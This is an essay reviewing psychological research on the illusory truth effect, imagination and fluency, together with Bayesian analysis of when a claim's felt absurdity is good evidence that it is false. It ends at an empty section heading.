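Claims about the future are also hard to judge because people can't observe the future and have to imagine it. In 2007 Ross Douthat wrote that it was easy to imagine middle-class anxiety defining American domestic debate for the next 20 years. Will Wilkinson replied that it is also easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the First World War, and mockingly proposed that a "robot gap" would be the central issue in American politics. It is now less clear which of the two predictions was the silly one. Their exchange prompted Robin Hanson to ask, in *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?*, whether such ease makes people's estimates too high or too low.

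Answering this question requires knowing both how much ease of imagination changes people's estimates and how much it should. Psychologists have mostly studied the first.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than the other group did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted.

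Some students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no difference to their predictions. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely by giving people a chain of causes. Carroll argued that imagining the event is enough, and attributed the effect to Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. But a student who imagines Carter winning probably imagines how he wins, so the students who did not have to explain the victory may have thought of causes anyway.

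The availability heuristic has held up in at least one large replication. FORRT's *Availability* records that about 2,900 people in the Many Labs 3 project repeated a classic task, judging whether certain letters appear more often as the first or the third letter of a word. They leaned towards first position by half a standard deviation, as the original researchers would have expected, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. This result supports the general idea but doesn't show that it applies to elections. There seems to be no direct replication of Carroll's experiments, and some of the students may have taken the request to picture a Carter victory as a hint.

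Other researchers did find similar effects with different events. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine being arrested for a crime or winning a contest, and those people came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In 1983 Anderson found that the more often people imagined doing something, such as donating blood, the more they expected to do it.

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012, first published in 1985) studied what happens when an event is very hard to imagine. Trying to imagine catching a disease made people think they were more likely to catch it when its symptoms were easy to imagine, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to imagine.

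This is some of the best evidence for a disfluency penalty, since trying to imagine the disease lowered belief. It would be stronger if the symptoms had been the same in both cases. A symptom that is hard to picture is often one that a person has never had or seen in anyone else, which is a fair reason to think it rare. People who try to picture it may simply notice that they have never come across it.

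Imagining something can also raise belief for reasons other than ease of processing. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) studied photographs shown next to trivia claims. They concluded that a related photograph affects judgement when a claim is easier or harder to process than people expected, but also helps people produce "pseudoevidence", details that seem to support the claim but don't. A mental picture might do the same. Mikell and Powell describe another possibility, proposed by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, that people at first believe any idea they consider and need further effort to reject it. If he is right, imagining an event makes it seem more likely because people never entirely undo that first belief.

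### Imagining the same thing again

Two studies from Daniel Schacter's laboratory at Harvard tested whether imagining an event repeatedly makes it seem more plausible. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew. They then combined these at random and asked the students to imagine positive, negative or neutral events involving each combination within the next five years. The next day, the students imagined half of the events four times each and the other half once, then rated them on five-point scales.

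De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) applied almost the same method to past events in *Coming to Grips With the Past*. Their participants recalled things that had happened to them and imagined them going differently. One person remembered missing a film because a friend's credit card didn't work, and imagined that it had worked. The researchers analysed data from 30 participants. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

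| Imagined event | Ease: once | Ease: four times | Plausibility: once | Plausibility: four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive future event | 3.04 | 4.02 | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative future event | 3.04 | 3.98 | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral future event | 3.04 | 3.77 | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Bad memory going better | 3.52 | 3.96 | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| Good memory going worse | 3.68 | 4.08 | 3.02 | 2.86 |
| Neutral memory going differently | 3.29 | 3.85 | 3.93 | 3.86 |

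Making an event easier to imagine doesn't always make it more believable. Repetition made every kind of event easier to imagine, but it reliably raised plausibility only for emotional future events. The plausibility of neutral future events barely changed, and alternatives to the past became less plausible.

De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people compare an alternative past with what they remember, and that the longer they dwell on it, the more they notice how much would have had to be different. People have no such memory to compare with a future event. If this explanation is right, making an absurd claim easier to imagine could make it seem less plausible when the claim contradicts something the listener is sure of. A forecast that breaks with everything in living memory may fall between these two cases, since no known fact rules it out but people have a firm idea of how things normally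 go.

Students may have been wrong to find emotional events more plausible after imagining them repeatedly. After imagining events once, they rated the negative ones less plausible than the neutral ones. This seems sensible, because 15 of the students told Szpunar and Schacter that they expected 18% of their daily experiences over the next five years to be negative and 44% to be neutral. After four rounds of imagining, the difference in plausibility ratings had disappeared.

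It isn't certain that ease was responsible. Students whose plausibility ratings rose more also tended to report larger rises in ease (correlation 0.42), but the link with emotional arousal was at least as strong (0.59). Both studies were small. The researchers asked about plausibility rather than likelihood because nearly all such specific events would have seemed very unlikely. A student could think it quite plausible to meet a certain friend at a certain stadium with a certain object, and still give it a tiny probability.

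Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more strongly in imagined future events that are more consistent with what they know about their own lives. Belief also tends to be stronger when the event is easy to imagine, the imagery is vivid, or the person has thought about the event before. Events that fit a person's life are presumably easier to imagine, so a link between ease and belief might only reflect the link between fit and belief.

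Difficulty processing or imagining an idea might affect what people do more than what they believe. The climate-change framework in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* starts from the observation that some futures guide people's actions and others don't, even when scientists have modelled them. It attributes this partly to imagination, since unprecedented futures are harder to imagine than ones that follow a familiar script. This is a proposal and not an experimental result, but one of the older experiments fits it. Gregory and colleagues found that homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. Someone might therefore accept that a strange disaster has a 10% chance of happening and still do nothing about it because they can't picture it.

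### When listing the ways makes an outcome seem less likely

In 2022 Karmarkar and Kupor reported that people can judge an outcome less likely when they learn the probability of every single pathway to it. They called this the Unlikelihood Effect and suggested that the low probability of each pathway makes people think of the whole outcome as unlikely. If people doubt strange outcomes because they can't see how they would happen, listing the ways should have the opposite effect.

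Suppose a company could fail in five mutually exclusive ways, each with an 8% chance. Its chance of failing is 5 × 8% = 40%, but a reader who sees "8%" five times may get the impression that failure is improbable.

Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, suspected that people were instead misreading the numbers. When they reanalysed the original experiments, they found that much of the effect came from a small group who gave extremely low estimates. A few such answers can lower the average even when most people are unaffected. If 90 people in the example correctly say 40% and ten say 5%, the average is 36.5%.

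People can arrive at an extremely low estimate by mistaking alternatives for steps. If an outcome requires several independent steps, its probability is the product of theirs, so five steps with an 8% chance each give about three in a million. The probabilities should be added instead when any one of several pathways is enough and only one can happen. People in the experiments may not have made this mistake, but it is easy to make when an argument lists many ways for something to go wrong.

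The Unlikelihood Effect is weak evidence that explaining a strange outcome makes people doubt it, because the paper concerns lists of probabilities. People who hear how gas escapes from a lake, without any numbers, may well find the danger easier to believe.

### An experiment on strangeness alone

None of these experiments varied only how novel a conclusion was. Symptoms that are hard to imagine may also be rarer, and counterintuitive scientific claims are strange but also contradict old beliefs. Experiments on reasoning come somewhat closer to isolating novelty, because the researchers supply the premises. Markovits and Vachon used rules such as "If one hits a glass with a feather, then the glass will break", and found that people's knowledge of feathers made the reasoning harder.

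The experiment in *Specificity effects in reasoning with counterintuitive and arbitrary conditionals* varied whether conditional rules were specific or unspecific. Participants accepted conclusions more strongly when the rule was specific, even if it was counterintuitive. They were told to reason as they would in daily life, so they were free to object. The wording of a premise can therefore make people more willing to accept a strange conclusion. But a specific rule may also mean something different from an unspecific one, in which case the effect may not come only from easier processing.

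A better experiment would use an invented world, so that the experimenter could control everything participants knew about it. Suppose they learn that surveys of a planet have found one in five lakes to be deadly. They then learn that one lake has tested positive, and that a positive result is eight times as likely for a deadly lake as for a safe one. The odds that this lake is deadly rise from 1 to 4 to 8 to 4, so every participant should give a probability of 67%.

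Beforehand, half of the participants would picture and describe a deadly lake, and the other half would do the same with something unrelated. The experimenter would explain that a computer had chosen the topics at random, because people might otherwise take their topic as a hint. If the group that pictured the lake answered 66% on average and the other group 55%, the 11-point difference would be a disfluency penalty, since both groups had the same evidence.

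The experimenter could vary the other kinds of difficulty separately. Some participants would read about "limnic eruptions" and others about gas escaping from lakes. Some would learn how the gas builds up and others wouldn't. This should make no difference to their answers, because the surveys already show how common deadly lakes are. To create a clash with existing belief, some would learn that only one lake in 50 is deadly. The correct answer would then drop to 14%, and only a larger drop would count as a mistake.

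To measure the reverse effect, the experimenter could tell a random half of the participants at the end that the lake was deadly and the others that it was safe. Everyone would then rate how easy the sentence "This lake is deadly" was to read. Any difference between the groups would show how much belief changes the feeling of ease.

The main weakness of this design is that nobody has lifelong convictions about lakes on an invented planet, so even a deadly lake might not feel absurd. A second version could use real but little-known facts that clash with strong intuitions. But the experimenter would first have to ask participants how likely they thought each fact was, and asking would make the facts more familiar.

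## How much does familiarity raise belief in an implausible claim?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the one on the invented planet, but many researchers have varied familiarity more simply, by showing people some statements twice. Psychologists call the resulting rise in belief the illusory truth effect.

### The average effect

Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies, published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. They estimated the average effect at *g* = 0.37, with a margin of error from 0.30 to 0.44. Like *d*, *g* is the difference in ratings between repeated and new statements, measured in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a value of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. On a six-point scale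 where ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, repetition adds about a quarter of a point.

The figure of 0.37 already includes a correction for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave out the rest. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results, a suspiciously high share. Small studies should give erratic results in both directions, but Ye and colleagues found few with weak or negative results. They therefore estimated how the effect shrinks as studies become more precise, and extrapolated to a perfectly precise study. This method is less reliable when studies differ a lot from each other, as these do. Many papers also left out statistics needed for the calculation, and different ways of filling the gaps gave averages from 0.35 to 0.44.

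The effect depends heavily on what people do when they first see or hear a statement. It averaged 0.47 when they only read or listened, 0.42 when they did an unrelated task such as rating how interesting the statement was, and only 0.10 when they had to judge whether it was true. This may matter a good deal for absurd claims, since someone who hears that elephants run faster than cheetahs will probably ask whether it is true without being prompted.

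When participants first encountered a statement with a sign that it was false, repetition on average made them believe it slightly less than a new statement (−0.18). Begg's participants, by contrast, went on believing a speaker they knew to be lying. Neither a general warning that some statements would be false nor the statements' actual truth reliably changed the effect of repetition. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41).

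Ye and colleagues did not compare plausible statements with implausible ones, and they left out studies that showed people a statement more than once before the test. Most of the studies they included used statements that participants could not easily judge, so the average may be a poor guide to absurd claims.

### Can repetition make the earth seem square?

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, tested four statements that practically nobody believes, including "The earth is a perfect square". Their 409 participants rated how interesting they found half of a larger set of statements, answered unrelated questions for about two minutes, and then rated the truth of the whole set from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The absurd statements averaged 1.11 when new and 1.13 when repeated, a difference that could easily be due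 to chance. False but believable trivia, such as "Angel Falls is in Brazil", rose from 3.39 to 3.77.

In a second experiment, 949 people saw fake political headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Most people disbelieved them, but seeing a headline once before raised its average rating from 1.65 to 1.77 on a four-point accuracy scale. The number of people who on average rated the fake headlines as accurate nearly doubled, from 38 to 73, but was still less than 8% of the sample. The effect persisted when the headlines had carried a label saying fact-checkers disputed them, and when they went against the reader's politics. Pennycook and colleagues concluded that repetition can't increase belief in a completely implausible statement, but can if the statement is even slightly plausible.

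Two of the three researchers soon questioned the first half of that conclusion. In 2019 Fazio, Rand and Pennycook argued that repetition might strengthen belief in every statement equally, and used a simulation to show how the answer scale could hide this for extremely plausible or implausible statements.

Each simulated statement has a level of plausibility. How true it seems each time varies randomly around that level, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the simulated person answers "true" if the result is above 0.5. If repetition adds 0.2 to how true every statement seems, the shares of "true" answers are as follows.

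| Plausibility of the statement | "True" when new | "True" when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (could go either way) | 50% | 65.5% |
| 0 (doubtful) | 15.9% | 27.4% |
| −0.5 (very implausible) | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| −1 (absurd) | 0.13% | 0.47% |

The boost is the same in every row, but it adds more than 15 percentage points in the first and only a third of a point in the last, because the absurd statement starts so far below the threshold that a small boost almost never lifts it over. An experiment with a few hundred people would probably miss an increase that small.

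Fazio and her colleagues then looked in real answers for signs that repetition raises belief in all statements equally. If it does, the visible gain should be largest for statements that half of people believe. If it helps implausible statements less, the gain should peak for statements that more than half believe. They had 503 people judge 80 statements, spread evenly from obviously false to obviously true. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers from 48% to 52% overall, and the gain was largest for statements that 53% of people believed (margin of error 49% to 59%).

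This is consistent with an equal boost but is weak evidence for one. The estimate was slightly above 50%, as we would expect if repetition does less for implausible statements, and the experiment was too imprecise to rule that out. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, turned the simulation into a formal statistical model and compared four versions of it with data from two earlier studies. They found that the visible effect is usually larger for ambiguous statements, but both sides of the dispute expect that.

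Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, used more repetition and a finer scale to try to detect the hidden boost. They took 16 of the least believable statements from the 2019 study, such as "Benjamin Franklin lived 150 years". Each of 232 people saw half of the statements five times, then rated all 16 from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). The new statements averaged −43.57 and the repeated ones −41.21.

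Repetition can raise belief in absurd statements, but only slightly in this experiment, where five exposures raised the average rating by 2.36 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment changed both the scale and the number of repetitions, so we can't tell which change made the effect detectable.

Only 53% of the participants rated the repeated statements higher on average than the new ones. Another 28% rated them lower, and 19% gave both the same average. The lower ratings may reflect differences between the statements rather than an effect of repetition, because each person's score compared only eight repeated statements with eight different new ones, and some statements are more believable than others.

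The scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points. Even if repetition had raised everyone's belief by exactly 2.36 points and the rest of the variation were noise, about 38% of people would have scored below zero. Many of those who showed no change had little room to show a decrease, because the group's average rating was −49.7, almost the lowest possible.

Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, give a formula for how reliable such individual scores are. It depends on the number of statements in each condition (*L*) and on γ, which is how much the true effect varies between people divided by how much one person's answers vary from statement to statement:

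reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/*L*)

With eight statements in each condition, 2/*L* is 0.25. If γ were 0.5, γ² would also be 0.25 and the reliability would be 0.5, so half of the variation in people's scores would be noise. We don't know γ for this experiment, but with so few statements it would have to be fairly high for us to trust any one person's score.

Bena, Rouard and Corneille (2023), in *You won't believe it!*, also found that people judged repeated clickbait statements truer than new ones, though repetition raised belief in clickbait less than in ordinary statements. They attributed the smaller effect to clickbait's implausibility rather than to people remembering where they had read it.

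### Conspiracy theories

Many conspiracy theories sound absurd, but unlike the claim that the earth is square, they have believers. In *Repetition could increase the perceived truth of conspiracy theories*, Béna, Rihet and colleagues (2023) asked 299 French speakers to judge 20 well-known theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landing, along with 20 trivia statements. One earlier exposure raised the share of "true" answers from 19% to 22% for the conspiracy theories and from 65% to 79% for the trivia.

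A rough calculation based on the 2019 simulation suggests that the answer scale does not fully explain this difference. A boost large enough to raise belief in trivia from 65% to 79% should raise belief in the conspiracy theories from 19% to about 32%, a rise ten points larger than the actual one. The calculation is rough because it treats all the trivia as equally plausible to everyone, and likewise all the conspiracy theories.

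Béna and colleagues point out that many participants must have heard the conspiracy theories before. In a French survey, 63% of people said they already knew the moon landing theory. If the first few exposures raise belief the most, one more will add little to belief in a famous theory but a lot to belief in an obscure fact about snakes.

Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, repeated the study with conspiracy theories and false trivia that were equally plausible to begin with. Using ratings from earlier groups of people, they paired statements whose averages differed by no more than 0.05 on a six-point scale. For example, they paired the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices (1.62) with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land (1.65).

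Among 296 new participants, repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 and that of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The gain for conspiracy theories was about half as large, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant in the main analysis (*p* = 0.061). It was small but significant in a second analysis (*p* = 0.044). Bowes and Fazio calculated that their study had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. They think such a small difference would not matter in practice even if it were real.

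Matching the statements for plausibility made the effects much more alike than in the French study. This supports the idea that low plausibility, rather than something special about conspiracy theories, explains much of the difference. But Bowes and Fazio did not match the statements for how often people had already heard them, so earlier exposure could explain some of the remaining difference. Most of their statements were also doubtful rather than absurd. Before the experiment, the average rating was about 2.6, and the theory that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone in killing President Kennedy scored 3.02.

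Both studies measured how inclined participants were to believe in conspiracies and to accept the first answer that comes to mind. They found no sign that either tendency changed the effect of repetition.

### More repetition

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested how belief grows over many exposures. For about an hour, 57 adults aged 35 or under rated how interesting they found little-known facts, such as how long giraffes are pregnant. Some facts appeared once and others 9, 18 or 27 times. A week later, they rated these facts and some new ones for truth on a six-point scale.

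| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating | Gain per additional exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | – |
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | 0.065 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.007 |
| 27 | 4.87 | 0.017 |

The first exposure produced half of the total gain. The next eight together added slightly less than that, and Hassan and Barber found no reliable differences between 9, 18 and 27 exposures. An earlier experiment with 51 people and up to nine exposures found a similar pattern.

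Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic, meaning belief rises by about the same amount each time the number of exposures doubles. A logarithmic curve fitted the data better than a straight line, but the actual gains shrank even faster than such a curve predicts. A logarithmic curve drawn through the first and last rows of the table predicts a gain of about a quarter of a point from the first exposure, and the actual gain was more than twice that.

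All of the statements were plausible and true, so we don't know whether absurd claims follow the same curve. Repetition might work more slowly on an absurd claim, because people start out so sure it is false. The repetition might also begin to irritate them. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition made readers more inclined to believe the claim, but it also made them suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief.

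### How far does repetition move people towards belief?

A statistically reliable effect can still leave people very far from believing a claim. We can judge its size by comparing it with the distance from people's initial rating to the middle of the scale, where they stop leaning towards "false".

| Statements and earlier exposures | New | Repeated | Middle of the scale | Share of the distance covered |
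|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd, one exposure (Pennycook and colleagues) | 1.11 | 1.13 | 3.5 | 1% |
| Absurd, five exposures (Lacassagne and colleagues) | −43.57 | −41.21 | 0 | 5% |
| Conspiracy theories, one exposure (Bowes and Fazio) | 2.83 | 2.91 | 3.5 | 12% |
| Fake headlines, one exposure (Pennycook and colleagues) | 1.65 | 1.77 | 2.5 | 14% |
| False trivia, one exposure (Pennycook and colleagues) | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.5 | all of it |

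Repetition raised ratings of the false trivia past the middle of the scale because they started just below it. It hardly changed ratings of the absurd statements. In Pennycook's experiment, the gap between absurd statements and false trivia was 2.28 points, six times as large as the biggest gain from repetition.

More repetition probably wouldn't close that gap. If belief in absurd statements follows a logarithmic curve, the results after five exposures in the experiment by Lacassagne and colleagues imply a gain of about 0.9 points each time the number of exposures doubles. At that rate, reaching the middle of the scale would take more than 200 trillion exposures. This is not a literal estimate, since belief might rise faster once it has left the bottom of the scale. But it is very hard to see how an advertiser or a politician could convince people that the earth is square through repetition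 alone.

A small shift can still be a serious error when a claim is improbable but important. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the ratings in that experiment rose from 6.4 to 8.8. Participants were not giving probabilities, but someone whose probability rose from 6.4% to 8.8% would have multiplied the odds by 1.4, as if they had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, without having learned anything. For the risk of a disaster, a difference of that size could reasonably change how much people are willing to spend on prevention.

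These results count against a strong version of the disfluency hypothesis. If people rejected absurd claims mainly because they were unfamiliar, making the claims familiar should restore much of the lost belief, but it restores very little. People reject the claim about elephants and cheetahs because of what they know about the two animals.

However, that claim was already easy to process because it is a short sentence about familiar animals, so repetition had little difficulty to remove. Reading a sentence five times would not clarify an unfamiliar concept or supply a missing explanation, so those kinds of difficulty could reduce belief by more than any effect these experiments measured.

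The experiments also differ from ordinary life. They mostly presented single sentences without supporting arguments, and tested people within minutes or weeks. Béna and colleagues advise caution about applying their results to social media, where a claim comes with a source, pictures and other people's reactions. Even when repetition raises belief, it may not change behaviour. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them more accurate than people who saw them once (2.56 against 2.18), but the two groups did not differ in whether they intended to get vaccinated.

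Years of public discussion might change belief far more than an hour of repeated trivia. Over those years, people also hear explanations of how a strange claim could be true, learn which experts accept it, and see whether events support it. Much of that change would therefore be a response to evidence, so a claim's slow rise to respectability does not show that people first rejected it because it was hard to process.

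## When is felt absurdity good evidence?

Even if claims felt absurd only because they were hard to process, people might still be right to trust the feeling, depending on how much more often false claims produce it than true ones do.

### Why ease can be a guide to truth

Reber and Unkelbach asked whether the ease of processing a statement is a good reason to believe it. They used the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard, that good reasons for belief come from mental processes that reliably produce true beliefs. They counted a process as reliable if it does better than chance, meaning it is right more than half the time.

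A cue can meet this standard even if the people using it don't know why it works. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. German students, who often knew only San Diego, did better than American students who knew both. Newspapers write more about big cities, so a city that foreigners recognise is probably large. People also ignore the cue when they know that a place is famous for another reason, as Chernobyl is.

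For ease of processing, Reber and Unkelbach started from Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They counted only statements that a person has met before, and assumed that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The two fluency terms then cancel:

P(true | fluent) = P(true) / [P(true) + P(false)] = P(true)

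If 90% of the statements someone has encountered are true, then 90% of the ones that are easy to process are true as well. Believing statements because they are easy to process therefore beats chance as long as most of the statements people encounter are true.

Under this assumption, however, ease doesn't help people tell true statements from false ones among those they have already heard, where its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Ease is useful only as a sign that a person has heard a statement before, since most statements people have heard are true. Reber and Unkelbach add that false statements may be less fluent because they fit less well with what people remember, which would make ease a better cue than the formula implies.

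Reber and Unkelbach give some evidence that the condition holds. For example, one study of cancer information found errors in fewer than 2% of cases, both on Wikipedia and in a professional database. The condition can fail in advertising and political campaigns, where people may repeat false claims on purpose.

People seem to rely on ease less than the formula allows. In one experiment, participants called about 59% of repeated statements true. If people say "true" 60% of the time and 90% of the statements are true, they will be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. Someone who believed every familiar statement would be right 90% of the time.

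### Claims that people have never heard before

This defence of trusting ease of processing doesn't justify rejecting strange claims, because it doesn't cover statements a person is encountering for the first time. Reber and Unkelbach say explicitly that having good reason to believe a fluent statement doesn't give someone good reason to disbelieve a new one.

Including unheard statements lowers the base rate enormously, because it brings in all the false answers that hardly anyone gives. A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper supposed that one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and that a third of the true statements are fluent but only one in 1,000 of the false ones. Then:

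P(true | fluent) = (1/3 × 1/1000) / (1/3 × 1/1000 + 1/1000 × 999/1000) ≈ 1/4

In a footnote, Reber and Unkelbach calculate a case where being easy to process multiplies the odds that a statement is true by about 333, but three out of four easy-to-process statements are still false. They use it to show how much their result depends on which statements they include.

The same figures show that difficulty can be weak evidence against a claim. Two-thirds of the true statements and 99.9% of the false ones are not fluent, so the likelihood ratio for a lack of fluency is about 2/3. A lack of fluency therefore lowers the chance that a statement is true from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,500. The statement is very doubtful, but almost entirely because of the low base rate.

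The figures are invented, but the asymmetry is more general. If fewer than half of the true statements in a field have become fluent, a statement's lack of fluency cannot cut the odds that it is true by more than half, even if no false statements have become fluent. Lack of fluency is even weaker evidence of falsehood under an authoritarian regime that suppresses true statements so that people don't become familiar with them.

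### The same calculation for felt absurdity

Felt absurdity may be a better guide than unfamiliarity, since a claim can feel absurd because it conflicts with what people know. To work out how much better, we can replace "fluent" with "feels absurd" in the first formula and include new claims.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims of some kind are true, and 60% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones feel absurd. Then 540 false claims and 20 true ones feel absurd, so a claim that feels absurd has a 20 in 560 chance of being true, or about 3.6%, compared with 10% for all the claims. If half of the true claims felt absurd instead, the chance would fall only to 50 in 590, or about 8.5%. The table keeps the 60% figure for false claims and varies the figure for true ones.

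| Share of true claims that feel absurd | Likelihood ratio of the feeling | Chance of truth if the claim feels absurd | Chance of truth if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1/3 | 3.6% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 5/6 | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| 60% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 4/3 | 12.9% | 5.3% |

In the third row, nine out of ten claims that feel absurd are false, but so are nine out of ten claims that don't, so the feeling isn't evidence either way. In the last row, felt absurdity is evidence that a claim is true. This could happen where most false claims come from swindlers, who have good reason to invent plausible ones.

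Suppose that calling a claim absurd means giving it a probability below 1%. The feeling of absurdity can justify that verdict only if it distinguishes false claims from true ones very reliably. For a claim that starts at 10%, the feeling would have to divide the odds by 11. For that to happen when 60% of false claims feel absurd, no more than about 5.5% of true claims can feel absurd.

True claims probably feel absurd much more often in some subjects than in others, and the history of ideas that once sounded absurd gives rough estimates of how often. Schwitzgebel (2014) argues in *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* that common sense serves people fairly well in practical dealings with objects and other people, but has been unreliable in cosmology, microphysics, probability theory and medicine. A feeling of absurdity is much better evidence against the claim that a neighbour's dog has written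 a letter than against the claim that time passes more slowly on a fast spaceship.

A claim's wording also matters. Suppose that unfamiliar wording makes half of the claims that would otherwise have sounded fine feel absurd. In the first row of the table, the share of false claims that feel absurd then rises from 60% to 80%, and the share of true ones from 20% to 60%. The feeling now lowers the chance that a claim is true only from 10% to 7.7%. If the claim still feels absurd after someone restates it in plain words, the reader has considerably stronger evidence that it is false.

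### Counting the same implausibility twice

Felt absurdity can enter the calculation through either the base rate or the likelihood ratio, but counting it in both is a mistake. The 10% in the example was the share of true claims among all claims of that kind. A reader could instead start with only the absurd-sounding ones, of which 3.6% are true. Every claim in that narrower class feels absurd, whether it is true or false, so the feeling now has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no reason to lower the figure further. A reader who lowers it anyway divides the odds by three a second time, from 1 to 27 down to 1 to 81, and ends up at 1.2%.

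The mistake is harder to notice when the reader has no explicit class in mind. Suppose an engineer gives a tiny prior to the claim that a perpetual-motion machine works, because it would violate the conservation of energy. If the claim also sounds ridiculous to her for that reason, she shouldn't doubt it further. The feeling is separate evidence only if it comes from something else, such as a half-noticed contradiction in the inventor's story.

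A similar problem arises when people pile up objections. *Common Sense as Evidence* (Kelly, 2008) discusses philosophical theories that imply there are no inanimate objects large enough to see, such as tables, mountains or banknotes. Kelly argues that if the existence of twenty-dollar bills counts against such a theory, the existence of ten-dollar bills hardly adds to the case.

Kelly nevertheless thinks it would be wrong to count all this as a single conflict with common sense. Beliefs about tables, mountains and money concern very different subjects, and people acquired them in very different ways, so together they weigh heavily against the theory. The same reasoning applies to other people's incredulity. If ten people with the same education laugh at an idea, their laughter may be little stronger as evidence than one person's, but if a chemist and an engineer object for unrelated reasons,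 their objections should count separately.

### Miracles and extraordinary claims

The philosopher David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In odds form, the miracle is more likely than not only if:

P(testimony | it happened) / P(testimony | it didn't) > prior odds against the miracle

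Suppose an event has a one in a million chance of having happened, and a very reliable witness says it did. The witness would certainly report the event if it had happened, and would report it only one time in 1,000 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the report raises the chance to about one in 1,000. The listener should take the event far more seriously but still think the witness is almost certainly wrong.

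Two more equally reliable, independent witnesses would raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. If they were only repeating what the first witness told them, the odds would not change.

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised a similar idea in his television series *Cosmos* (1980) with the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". In odds form, this means that a claim with a very low prior needs evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. Such evidence can look ordinary. Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes' theorem, replied to Hume that people rightly believe a newspaper's report of a lottery result, although any particular result was extremely improbable beforehand.

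Suppose the lottery has a million tickets and the newspaper prints the wrong number one time in 1,000. If ticket 482,913 won, the chance that the paper prints that number is 99.9%. If another ticket won, the paper would print 482,913 only if it made a mistake and happened to pick that number out of all the wrong ones, and the chance of that is about one in a billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about a billion, and a reader who sees 482,913 in the paper should be 99.9% sure that it won.

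Reports of miracles rarely have this advantage. A misprint could produce any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so it is very unlikely to produce a particular one. But people who invent or imagine miracles tend to choose the same few kinds, so a false report of a ghost is not especially unlikely.

Strange scientific theories can overcome a tiny prior by making surprising predictions that come true. Kelly notes that this works even for someone who thinks the theory is almost certainly false, because they can check the prediction without any sympathy for the theory. Suppose a theory has a one in a million chance of being true, and it predicts a measurement so precisely that it would match by luck only one time in 10,000. If the prediction succeeds, the theory's probability rises to about 1%. A second, independent success like this raises it to about 99%.

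Kelly thinks science can overturn common sense more easily than philosophy can because scientific theories make predictions that observation could confirm. A theory that there are no chairs makes no such predictions. Kelly notes that nobody would confirm it by finding too few places to sit.

Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* makes a demand like Sagan's for claims with enormous stakes. If the stakes are high enough, an advocate doesn't need to show that a claim is probable, because even a 1% chance that it is true would make it important. The post objects to assigning such a probability to an initially implausible claim without substantial new evidence, and asks for extensive argument.

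The objection is sound if the claim's prior probability was, say, one in a million, because raising that to 1% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. But someone who gives the claim 1% may think that one in a million was never a reasonable prior. The objection can't settle that disagreement, because the low prior is one of its premises.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

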